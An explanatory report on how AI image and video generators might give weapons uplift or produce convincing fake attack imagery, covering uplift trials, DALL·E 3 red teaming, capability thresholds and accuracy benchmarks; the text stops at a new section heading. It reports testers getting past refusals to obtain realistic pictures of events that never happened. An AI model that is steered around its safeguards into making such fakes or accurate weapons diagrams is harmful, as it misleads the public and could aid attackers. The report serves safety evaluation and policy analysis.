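# Weapons Uplift and Fake Weapons Imagery from AI Image and Video Generators

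## What uplift means and how a generated picture can do harm

Image generators are AI models that make pictures from a written description or from other pictures, and video generators do the same for moving images. Both are now ordinary consumer products. Most of what people make with them is harmless, but two uses involving weapons are not. Someone could ask for a diagram that teaches them to make an explosive or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and then follow it. Someone could also ask for a photograph of an attack that never happened and post it, and other people could react as if the attack were real.

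OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats these as separate problems in its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) discusses convincing fakes of real people, places and events under one heading, and infographics that might help a novice make a dangerous substance under another. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) keeps the split. The split makes sense because a picture that would serve one purpose well may be useless for the other.

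### Pictures to follow and pictures to believe

A weapons diagram has to be correct in every detail that matters, and the person most likely to rely on it is the person least able to check it. Similarly, if a generated assembly leaflet for a bookcase swaps two of the screws, the bookcase falls down. An experienced joiner would notice the mistake but would not need the leaflet. A polished drawing may make the problem worse, because it gives a beginner no reason to doubt it.

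A fake photograph doesn't have to be accurate to do harm. Smoke can rise from the wrong side of the building and the lettering on the fire engine can be gibberish, as long as people sell shares or evacuate a hospital before anyone looks closely.

*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), a law review article, describes a poor fake that many people believed even though the original was easy to find and journalists exposed the forgery. Someone had altered a magazine's footage of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that González seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Part of the explanation, according to the article, is that people like to pass on news that is negative and new, and falsehoods are often both. It cites a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than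 accurate ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that started them. Human users, rather than automated accounts, were responsible for the gap.

American hoax law also depends on whether people could reasonably believe the hoax. In 2001 it was already a felony to claim falsely that there was a bomb on an airplane, but the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Hoax Legislation in the 107th Congress* explained that the law did not cover a hoax about a biological, chemical or nuclear danger if it contained no specific threat. The House of Representatives voted 423 to 0 that December for a bill to punish such hoaxes, and Congress made a similar offense federal law in 2004. Under the U.S. Code's *False information and hoaxes* (2010), a person commits the offense by deliberately conveying false information about an attack in circumstances where others "may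 reasonably" believe it, even if no weapon exists. The penalty is a fine or up to five years in prison, rising to twenty years if the hoax leads to serious injury and to life if someone dies. The court must also order the offender to repay local and state governments for the cost of the emergency response, which suggests that much of the harm comes from the response itself. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on these hoaxes, one speaker gave the example of a false report that empties a hospital.

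None of this needs AI, since an old photograph with a new caption can start a panic. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers an earlier image generator, lists scale, realism and efficiency as the factors to consider when assessing what a generator changes. It adds that the risk from a misleading image depends greatly on its context and on how it spreads. An examiner therefore cannot judge how dangerous a fake is from the image alone, because the same picture of a burning building is harmless in a film director's folder and dangerous on an account that looks like a news agency's.

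### How to measure uplift

An examiner also cannot judge the danger of weapons instructions from the image alone, but for a different reason. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Those other tools, such as a search engine, textbooks or a text chatbot, are the baseline. Novice uplift is uplift to someone without specialist training in the field.

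A hypothetical trial with a harmless but fiddly job, rebuilding a bicycle's gear hub, shows how uplift is measured. Novices are randomly assigned to two groups, and 10% finish the job with a search engine alone, while 12% finish with the search engine and an image generator. The uplift is two percentage points. Most of those who finish with the generator would have finished without it, and 88% of their group fail. An examiner who saw only the generator's handsome exploded view of the hub, with every part labeled, might well conclude that the generator teaches people to rebuild hubs.

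Likewise, a picture that looks dangerous shows only that the generator will draw such a thing. It may not enable anyone to do something they could not do before, because the drawing may be wrong, a library book may contain the same one, or the hard part of the job may be something else.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. Suppose 12% of novices finish the hub with a search engine and a text chatbot, and the figure stays at 12% when they also get the image generator. The whole package gives two percentage points of uplift over the search engine alone, but the pictures contribute none of it. Anyone who reports an uplift figure therefore has to name the comparison, especially for an image generator built into a chatbot.

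An experiment like the one with the bicycle hub is called an uplift trial, and researchers have run these on weapons-related tasks with language models. They are hard to do well. With 100 people in each group, a rise from 10% to 12% means two extra successes, which could easily be luck. To detect such a rise reliably (by convention, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), a trial would need roughly 3,800 people in each group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift trials in biology, software, law and other fields. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants. A trial of that size can detect a large uplift but could miss a small one.

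*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how leading organizations define "uplift" differently. In its account, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI, while the British government's AI institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, in a 2024 document, used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which is a different quantity because a model can score better than its predecessor without improving its users' performance.

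Measured uplift also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, compares a model's help with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed date makes gradual increases in danger easier to notice. If each new model were compared only with last year's, many small steps could add up to a large danger without any single step looking alarming. One of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. But by the 2021 standard, a generator could in principle count as providing new help with a picture of something that any chatbot of 2026 would explain in a paragraph. The 2021 comparison measures how far AI as a whole has changed the danger, but shows very little about what the latest image generator adds.

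OpenAI's "novice", incidentally, is not quite a person off the street. OpenAI means anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject.

### What a weapon takes besides information

Someone with a perfect diagram would still be a long way from having a weapon. The DALL·E 3 card describes information as one "ingredient" among several. A would-be attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules often make hard to get. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, points out that governments keep much of the necessary expertise classified, and that a builder would still need fissile material and specialized equipment.

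*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates uplift in what people know from uplift in their practical skill at the bench. Much of that skill depends on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up only through years of practice. A novice with a chatbot might do well in a written exam on laboratory work and still fail when they try to do the work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, because a language model can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. OpenAI has conceded part of the point in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

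The disagreement is largely about how much of a craft can be written down, and pictures make it harder to settle. People learn knots and knitting from pictures and videos because these show some things that a paragraph cannot convey. If a generator showed the hand movements correctly, it might therefore lower the skill barrier a little faster than text does, though this is speculative. People would still need materials and equipment, which pictures cannot supply.

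Making a fake involves no physical obstacle of this kind. Chesney and Citron observe that a dangerous technology spreads slowly when it depends on something tangible and scarce, such as plutonium, whereas the ability to make convincing fakes depends only on knowledge and software. Once a generator has produced a picture of an explosion, the person who wanted it needs only an audience.

### How developers test for these harms

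Most of the evidence about image generators and weapons comes from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. The testers are sometimes specialists in the relevant weapons, as when OpenAI had experts request weapons diagrams from DALL·E 3 in 2023. Red teaming is quick and finds problems that nobody thought to look for, but it does not measure uplift. It usually has no comparison group, and Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

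If an expert finds that a diagram is wrong in ways that matter, that diagram is unlikely to help a novice much. If the expert finds it accurate, we still don't know whether it provides uplift, because nobody has yet checked what the novice could have found elsewhere or whether they could use the diagram. A batch of wrong diagrams also does not prove that the generator cannot draw a right one. OpenAI cautions that red teaming is not meant to assess every risk comprehensively.

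Developers usually publish the results in a system card, which some call a model card. The DALL·E 3 card covers how OpenAI filtered the training data, which requests the product refuses, what the red teamers tried and what work remained. These documents are essential but often short on detail. One specialist complained to Paskov and colleagues that readers often cannot tell from a model card whether participants in an uplift trial had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project.

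A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it can help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a human. At that level, the safeguards must be in place during development. Google's equivalent is the critical capability level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines this as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes steps to reduce it.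 In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, to spot less extreme risks sooner.

A company may treat a model as past a threshold without having shown that it is. OpenAI says it has done this when it could not rule out that the model had passed it. "Treated as High" is therefore a precaution, and readers have to check the tests to see how much evidence supports it.

Thresholds suit weapons instructions much better than they suit fakes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves them for severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not meet its criteria, and it handles deceptive images through usage rules, filters and labels that record where a picture came from. Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation, but Flynn and colleagues describe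 it as a model changing people's beliefs and behavior over the course of their interactions with it, which sounds more like a persuasive chatbot than a single picture that strangers pass around. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, describes its approach as exploratory, and favors monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

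## DALL·E 3 in 2023: experts find the weapons diagrams wrong

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT in autumn 2023. Users described a picture to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, which either refused or wrote a more detailed description and passed it to the image generator. OpenAI published the model's system card on October 3. Less than a page of it concerns CBRN weapons, but that section is an early public record of what happened when experts asked an image generator for weapons diagrams.

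### What the experts asked for and what they got

The testers wanted to know whether DALL·E 3 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or disperse CBRN weapons. OpenAI had asked the same question about GPT-4 a few months earlier, and its *GPT-4 System Card* uses much of the same wording. Because pictures raise different problems from text, the testers this time asked for diagrams and visual instructions.

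The experts found "minimal risk" because the pictures were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and an attacker would still need materials and equipment. OpenAI printed two of the pictures, a cutaway drawing of a munition and a nerve-agent molecule, with a caption calling both scientifically inaccurate. The caption does not list the errors, which is just as well, because a list would help readers correct them.

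DALL·E 3 seems to have been bad at technical drawing in general, not just at drawing weapons. The testers found mistakes in chemistry, biology and physics, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "unfit and incapable" for such uses. Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI made the diagrams wrong on purpose.

### The people who did the testing

OpenAI thanks sixteen testers by name in the card. Of these, Dan Kaszeta has the most obvious credentials for judging a picture of a chemical weapon. According to *Dan Kaszeta*, a profile from the British defense institute RUSI, he served in the US Army's Chemical Corps and advised the White House Military Office on preparing for chemical and biological attacks. He later joined the Secret Service team that protected the president from such attacks, and has written a history of nerve agents.

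Lauren Kahn had already tested GPT-4. She was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who studied how AI might make unintended conflict between countries more or less likely (Gaulkin, 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*).

Others on the list knew more about deception and online harm. Matthew Groh of Northwestern University researches deepfakes. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* describes a later experiment in which his team asked more than 50,000 people to tell AI-generated photographs from real ones. Hannah Rose Kirk works on AI safety, bias and hate speech, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Hannah Kirk*, and previously worked on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute.

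OpenAI did not publish who tested what, so it isn't certain that Kaszeta examined the nerve-agent picture, though he very likely did. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company gave priority to the natural sciences, among other fields, when it chose testers for GPT-4. For DALL·E 3, it was more interested in experience with misinformation and bias. The weapons diagrams therefore probably got less of the experts' attention than the fakes did.

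### Fake events were already convincing

Many requests for misleading photographs failed too, because the system refused them or produced something unconvincing. But the testers found ways around both obstacles and got realistic pictures of events that never happened. One picture in the card shows a nuclear installation in a desert with large trucks parked nearby, in grainy black and white like footage from a distant security camera. Another shows a crowd of climate protesters in a city.

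Hardly anyone who saw the fake desert picture would know what a real nuclear site looks like from far away, so it only had to match a vague expectation to be convincing. The poor picture quality also helps, since people expect security footage to be blurry and don't question the missing detail.

The testers had less success with official documents. They tried to make realistic ones because DALL·E 3 was better at lettering than earlier generators, but they concluded that other applications still did the job better. Like a weapons diagram, a forged certificate needs exact wording and layout, and somebody is likely to check them. In 2023, DALL·E 3 was already quite good at pictures that only had to give a general impression, but it was poor at any that had to be accurate in detail.

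OpenAI had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2, the previous model, for misinformation over the preceding year, but it warned that this could change as photorealism improved. It was therefore developing ways to flag photorealistic images for review and to trace images back to DALL·E 3. The system card's section on future work contains no similar warning that the weapons diagrams might become accurate.

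### How much evidence stood behind "minimal risk"

The card gives little indication of how thoroughly the testers searched for a useful diagram. OpenAI did not publish how many weapons pictures the testers requested, what share the system refused, or how large a risk would have counted as more than minimal.

The card gives no numbers for its weapons finding, though other parts of it are much more precise. To test whether DALL·E 3 would still draw public figures, OpenAI ran 500 requests that it had previously found likely to produce them. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image generator's own safeguards stopped another 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure.

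Secrecy explains some of the missing detail. Gaulkin reported that Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher credited with the weapons red teaming of GPT-4, wrote at the time that the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That is a good reason to withhold the requests and most of the pictures, but it's much harder to see how the number of requests would help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI may also have had a scale for rating risk, since Ahmad and colleagues say testers commonly record a risk level for each finding, such as low, medium or high, with notes on how they chose it. The card includes no scale or ratings.

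There is also no comparison with other sources. GPT-4's testers had made a rough comparison by putting the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without reducing the accuracy of the information.

Soon after the DALL·E 3 test, OpenAI ran a controlled uplift trial of GPT-4, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students with at least one university biology course took part. A randomly chosen half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five research tasks, and specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither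 increase was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both, and OpenAI called the uplift mild at most.

The trial found no time savings, though earlier testers had reported saving hours. The two results may be compatible, because participants needed only 20 to 30 minutes for each task and could hardly have saved hours. But they show how much a finding can depend on the tasks and the comparison used, and the DALL·E 3 card doesn't describe either one.

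By 2025, a common threshold for CBRN risk was whether a model helped users beyond what sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals already offered, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Comparing DALL·E 3 with those sources matters less while its weapons diagrams are wrong.

### What refusals and scarce materials can prove

Refusals make a product safer, but they also hide what the model would have drawn. In OpenAI's test of 500 requests for public figures, the safeguards stopped nearly 63%, so reviewers saw pictures for little more than a third. If the weapons test went similarly, the experts would have based their verdict on accuracy only on the requests that got through, which were probably the milder ones.

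Testers can avoid this by using a version without the safeguards. Kahn told Gaulkin that she had spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly in its "non-safety" version, to find the upper limits of its knowledge. The experts in OpenAI's uplift trial also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The DALL·E 3 testers used both ChatGPT and the API, a connection for software developers, and the safeguards sometimes differed between the two. The card's examples reflect ChatGPT. OpenAI did not record whether anyone asked for weapons diagrams with all the safeguards off.

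The need for materials and equipment is a better-supported reason for calm. John Burden, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Gaulkin he was not sure research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted such a weapon. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks was glad that OpenAI had pointed out how much else a weapon requires. Both were talking about GPT-4, but the point applies to pictures too.

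However, scarce materials reduce the danger from every source of information, including textbooks and flawless diagrams, so they are no evidence that DALL·E 3 in particular was harmless. OpenAI also did not say how much of the low risk it attributed to each reason, so readers of the system card could not work out how dangerous DALL·E 3 would be if its drawings became accurate.

OpenAI's reply to most of these complaints is that it presented the red teaming as an exploration of abilities that might change the risks, not as a full assessment. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, adds that red teaming favors breadth over depth and cannot by itself quantify how likely or severe a harm is.

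DALL·E 3 drew the molecule wrong, so OpenAI had little reason to run an uplift trial on it. The GPT-4 trial needed a hundred vetted participants, supervised sessions of up to five hours and expert graders.

That defense is weaker for the words "minimal risk", which do describe the size of a risk. The testers' evidence shows only that experts looked for a useful weapons diagram and did not report finding one. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, a news report from the time, went further than the card and said that OpenAI considered such uses "unproblematic".

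### Inaccuracy as a safety argument

Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer could make this argument properly. A red team first works out how people could cause serious harm with the system if it had no restrictions. The team then designs tasks that a model would have to be able to do to help with any of those plans. Next, the developer trains the model specifically to do the tasks. If the model still fails, and the training method reliably brings out whatever ability a model has, the developer has good grounds for saying that it is incapable. Refusals don't count as evidence, because the argument has to hold even for a system with every restriction removed.

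OpenAI reported no such training for DALL·E 3. The card therefore shows that the model drew inaccurate diagrams when experts asked for them, but not what it might have drawn after extra training. This gap probably did not matter much for DALL·E 3. OpenAI had not released the model's weights, so outsiders could not have retrained it, and a novice would have had to use it as it was. The conclusion that DALL·E 3 was little use to a would-be weapon maker in October 2023 still looks right.

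An inability argument applies only to the model tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on such arguments at first but lose them if capabilities keep growing, because systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Developers then have to argue that a system's abilities will not cause unacceptable harm, which depends much more on safeguards.

Image generators were always likely to lose this protection, because the flaw that spoiled the weapons diagrams presumably spoiled harmless ones too. Teachers, students and engineers want accurate diagrams, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix the flaw. It could try to keep weapons out of the training data or block requests for them, but a generator that learns to draw harmless molecules correctly may also draw dangerous ones correctly.

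Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described a much more capable generator that could reliably put text into pictures. OpenAI acknowledged that, without safety controls, the generator could provide "schematics and instructions for making weapons". In 2026, expert reviewers judged that some pictures from a later ChatGPT generator could help a novice.

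## How accurate generated diagrams and videos have become

DALL·E 3's weapons diagrams were wrong in 2023, and so were its drawings of ordinary chemistry and biology. Many of those mistakes came from the generator's design, which developers have since changed twice.

### Why early generators garbled labels

DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to millions of captioned pictures and teach a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, following a written description.

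The network learns what a kind of picture usually looks like. This works well for clouds, which can have almost any shape, but less well for labels, which have only one correct spelling. If the network swaps two letters in "mitochondrion", the result still looks almost exactly like a labeled cell, so training barely penalizes the mistake. The network also typically receives the description of the picture as numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and these carry little information about spelling. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) recounts that lettering was so difficult that researchers built specialized methods for it in 2023. Structures go wrong in a similar way. A piano keyboard can look fine to most people even if its black keys are in the wrong groups and a pianist couldn't play it.

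DALL·E 3 was also limited because it received only text from GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 could explain how the chambers of the heart connect, it had to fit that explanation into a paragraph, and a separate model with much less knowledge drew the image.

The same weakness still turns up in 2026. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) examines PaperBanana, a system in which a language model plans a scientific diagram and an image generator draws it from text alone. PaperBanana's diagrams often contain arrows that connect to nothing. The paper suggests that giving the image generator only text is a likely cause, and its own system gives the generator a draft diagram to work from instead.

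### Drawing, planning and searching in one model

In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, its main language model at the time. OpenAI described the generator as "embedded natively" in the model and able to use everything the model knew. The generator no longer relied on a paragraph of text from a separate system for all its information. Its lettering became reliable enough for menus and posters.

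Later generators plan before they draw. According to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026), an informal account of OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the model first works out where each object should go, then spaces the objects so they don't overlap, and checks the spelling and position of the text before it draws anything. Some of Google's generators can also search the web first. A generator that looks up the parts of a flower doesn't have to rely on its training for them, but it can still use a bad source or put a correct label on the wrong part.

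### Exams for image generators

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 1,000 drawing problems in ten subjects, from chemistry to music, based on college-level exams and existing collections of test questions. Each problem has a reference picture and about seven yes-or-no checks, such as whether a molecule has the right number of carbon atoms. GPT-5, a language model, marks the drawings. The strict score is the percentage of drawings that pass every check and are nearly perfect in spelling, logic and readability. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

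| Generator | Strict score | Relaxed score | Strict score in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.4% | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1% | 62.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5% | 81.5% | 39.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 93.0% | 60.2% |

GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI sold to software developers, got only 13% of the drawings fully right, so building the generator into a language model had not been enough to make its diagrams dependable. Roughly a year later, in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 74.6% on the same strict measure and 93.8% on the relaxed one.

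The first two generators in the table scored far below the others. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Results also varied a lot by subject. Nano Banana Pro got 97.6% of the history drawings fully right but only 55.6% of the mathematical ones, probably because geometry leaves less room for approximation.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (June 2026) introduced a harder test that uses 1,300 illustrations from natural-science journals. Experts with doctorates described each one, and the generators tried to recreate the illustration from that description. An AI grader then compared the result with the original element by element, using a list that human experts had corrected.

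GPT Image 2 followed the instructions best, with an overall score of 0.664 out of 1. It did well on what a casual viewer notices, scoring 0.886 for layout and 0.809 for drawing the right objects. It did worse on what someone following the diagram would need, scoring 0.573 for the relations between objects, such as which arrow points where, and 0.389 for text labels, which had to match exactly, be readable and sit on the right object.

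GPT Image 2's much better result on GenExam is consistent with its result on journal illustrations, which are crowded and whose labels had to match exactly. The same pictures can also get very different scores from different judges. *The Agentic Scientist* had two language models judge diagrams that PaperBanana had made with GPT Image 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 56.5 out of 100, its highest score for any system, while GPT-6 Astra gave them 18.3, its lowest. Gemini had missed loose arrows that GPT-6 Astra treated as disqualifying. The stricter score is presumably more useful to someone who has to build a machine from the diagram.

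These scores are also slightly out of date because OpenAI released a newer generator on November 4, 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), puts usage at 4 billion images a week and emphasizes speed and easier editing. The new generator's diagrams are probably at least as accurate as GPT Image 2's, but none of these tests included it.

### How small errors add up

An accuracy of 95% per detail is rather poor for a diagram in which every detail has to be right. Suppose a diagram has 20 details, the generator gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole diagram is correct is then *p*²⁰, which is about 36% when *p* is 0.95.

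If a diagram has 20 details and errors are independent, a generator with 95% accuracy per detail would get the whole diagram right 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy per detail, that rises to 82%. To get 95% of diagrams fully right, the generator would need about 99.7% accuracy per detail.

The last few percentage points of accuracy therefore matter a great deal. A generator that improves from 95% to 99% accuracy on each part of a diagram produces more than twice as many flawless diagrams. This helps explain why Nano Banana Pro's relaxed score on GenExam is about a seventh higher than GPT-Image-1.5's, while its strict score is about two-thirds higher.

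Errors tend to cluster, so more diagrams are flawless than the simple formula predicts by treating errors as independent. A generator that misinterprets a problem gets several details wrong at once, and it may get everything right on an easy one. GenExam gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If Nano Banana Pro's relaxed score of 93% were its accuracy on each of seven independent checks, about 60% of its drawings would pass them all. In fact, 70% did, even though the strict score has extra conditions.

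The formula also assumes that all 20 details matter. If only five do, a generator with 95% accuracy per detail gets all five right 77% of the time. Only someone who knows the subject can tell which details matter.

Users can also request the same diagram several times. If each attempt has an independent 36% chance of being flawless, five attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one flawless diagram. An expert could pick it out, but a novice would have no good way to choose among five polished drawings. A red team that tests whether a generator can ever draw something correctly may therefore get much more worrying results than a trial that tests whether novices end up with a correct drawing.

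### People can prefer a diagram that is wrong

Google publishes another kind of score, based on what people like. Raters compare pictures that different generators made from the same request, and Google turns their choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to rank themselves. Only the gap between two ratings matters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives Google's generator 1268 for infographics and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 a score of 1087. The standard formula converts a gap of 181 points into a probability:

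1 / (1 + 10^(−181/400)) ≈ 0.74

Raters should therefore prefer Google's infographic about 74% of the time. Google had some advantage in the comparison because its generator had web search turned on and was more than six months newer.

But a rater can prefer one of two infographics when both are wrong. Raters can see at once that a layout is clear, but they may need specialist knowledge to spot a false statement. The same model card reports a gap of only 85 points between the two generators on a separate test of factual accuracy in educational pictures, which corresponds to a preference of about 62%. So at least some of Google's lead in infographics may have come from presentation.

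Google DeepMind acknowledges that the generator is "limited in advanced capabilities with world knowledge, 3D reasoning and factuality", and that it renders small text poorly and sometimes confuses left and right. These flaws are serious in an assembly diagram. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), published three months later for a different generator, lists the same limits.

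In that second card, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 1114 for factual infographics with planning and search switched on, and 1074 without them. A 40-point gap means that raters would choose the version with planning and search about 56% of the time, a fairly small advantage. Search may help more with obscure subjects than with the ones Google tested.

Human illustrators were still ahead in October 2026, at least for scientific papers. *SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 read each paper and write instructions for Gemini 3 Pro Image, which drew a diagram. Three doctoral students compared it with the human-made diagram published in the paper. They preferred the human diagram in 70 of the 105 pairs on which they broadly agreed, and the generated one in the other 35. That is often enough that a professional-looking diagram is no longer evidence that a professional made it.

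### Videos look better than their physics

In a video, objects also have to move and change as they would in real life. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its second video generator, says that earlier models showed impossible events to satisfy a request. For example, if a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway. According to OpenAI, the ball would bounce off the backboard in Sora 2, though the model still made many mistakes.

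Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, compared generated videos with real footage. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 physical experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator is given the start of a scene and has to produce the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A generator gets a perfect score if its videos differ from the real footage only as much as the two real takes differ from each other. According to the project's website, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, the early models' physical understanding is "severely limited", and a realistic look doesn't imply such understanding.

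In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear instructions or irrelevant movement in more than half of the benchmark's test videos. After they corrected these and changed the scoring, xAI's Grok Imagine Video came first among six generators with 34.8 out of 100, and Sora 2 scored 26.5. A generator also loses points if it shows a plausible outcome that differs from the filmed one, so the lost points don't all reflect incorrect physics.

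With the original instructions and the corrected scoring, Sora 2's score also fell from 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 to an average of 15.7 in April 2026, shortly before OpenAI closed the product. A company can change a model that it runs on its own servers, so test results, including those from safety tests, may no longer apply a few months later.

Other benchmarks rely on people's sense of what is physically possible. In VideoPhy-2, each video gets one score from one to five for how well it matches its description and another for how well it obeys everyday physics. The main result is the share of videos that score at least four on both. Both scores are needed because a generator can avoid physical mistakes by showing almost nothing. *PhysVid* (2026) reports that one model, Wan-14B, scored 0.59 for physics on VideoPhy-2 but 0.29 for matching the description.

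*PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) used the same two scores, but with a detailed checklist for each description, fixed before anyone saw a video. In one description, someone turns the switch on a desk lamp and the lamp lights. The best of ten generators, Seedance 2.5, produced a video that both matched its description and was physically plausible 44.2% of the time. Google's Veo 3.1 did so 36.2% of the time, and several small open-weight models scored below 8%.

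Larger open-weight models can do much better. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people to rate videos against 13 physical laws, and the largest version of the open-weight model Wan 2.2 tied with Veo 3.1 at 3.28 out of 5. In GenExam, no open-weight model came close to the leaders. Filters on commercial products may therefore limit access to accurate diagrams more than access to realistic video.

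A generator can also produce frames that look realistic but show objects moving inaccurately. *RigidBench* (2026) measured how closely generated frames resembled real ones and how accurately solid objects moved. A smaller version of Wan 2.2 produced the frames most like real ones, while the Seedance models produced the most accurate movement but the frames least like real ones.

Physics errors in generated video offer little protection against fake attack footage, because in the physics tests, markers who know what to look for mostly judge a simple event in plain view. Older generators' tendency to force the requested outcome might even help a hoaxer who wants footage of a building collapsing and doesn't need the physics to be right.

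Physical errors matter much more in a video meant to teach a practical skill. Chen and colleagues mostly left people out of their test because generators often distort human bodies. A lesson in laboratory technique would mostly show hands at work, so generated video was probably still a poor way to teach such skills in late 2026.

### What harmless diagrams reveal about hazardous ones

The GenExam scores show that developers can no longer rely on generators being bad at technical drawing, the weakness that spoiled DALL·E 3's weapons diagrams. But a generator that draws well may still lack the information that a hazardous diagram requires. Thousands of textbooks cover exam subjects, so a generator was probably trained on many correct versions of each diagram. Correct weapons diagrams are rarer, especially if developers filter the training data. Web search could fill some of the gaps, but it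 could also introduce mistakes that a novice wouldn't recognize.

The benchmarks' instructions also help the generator a lot. GenExam's average 75 words and specify in detail what the drawing must contain. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, GPT Image 2 scored only 0.334 for adding useful details that were in the original illustration but not in the instructions. A novice who doesn't know what a diagram should include can't ask for it and may not notice what is missing.

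The tests omit some of the most relevant kinds of drawing. SciDiagBench leaves out chemical structures, diagrams of physical principles and mechanical engineering drawings because specialized software does these better. Uplift should be measured against what people can already do, including with that software. A generator that draws molecules correctly only matches programs chemists have used for decades, although it may be easier for a beginner to use.

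A low score on harmless diagrams doesn't prove that a generator is safe either. A strict grader fails a drawing for one misspelled label, which a reader might easily ignore, but a single error in a vital place could make a drawing useless. Someone with the right expertise has to examine a hazardous diagram to find out which kind of error it contains, as reviewers later did for ChatGPT's generators.

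## ChatGPT's image generators in 2025 and 2026: some pictures could help a novice

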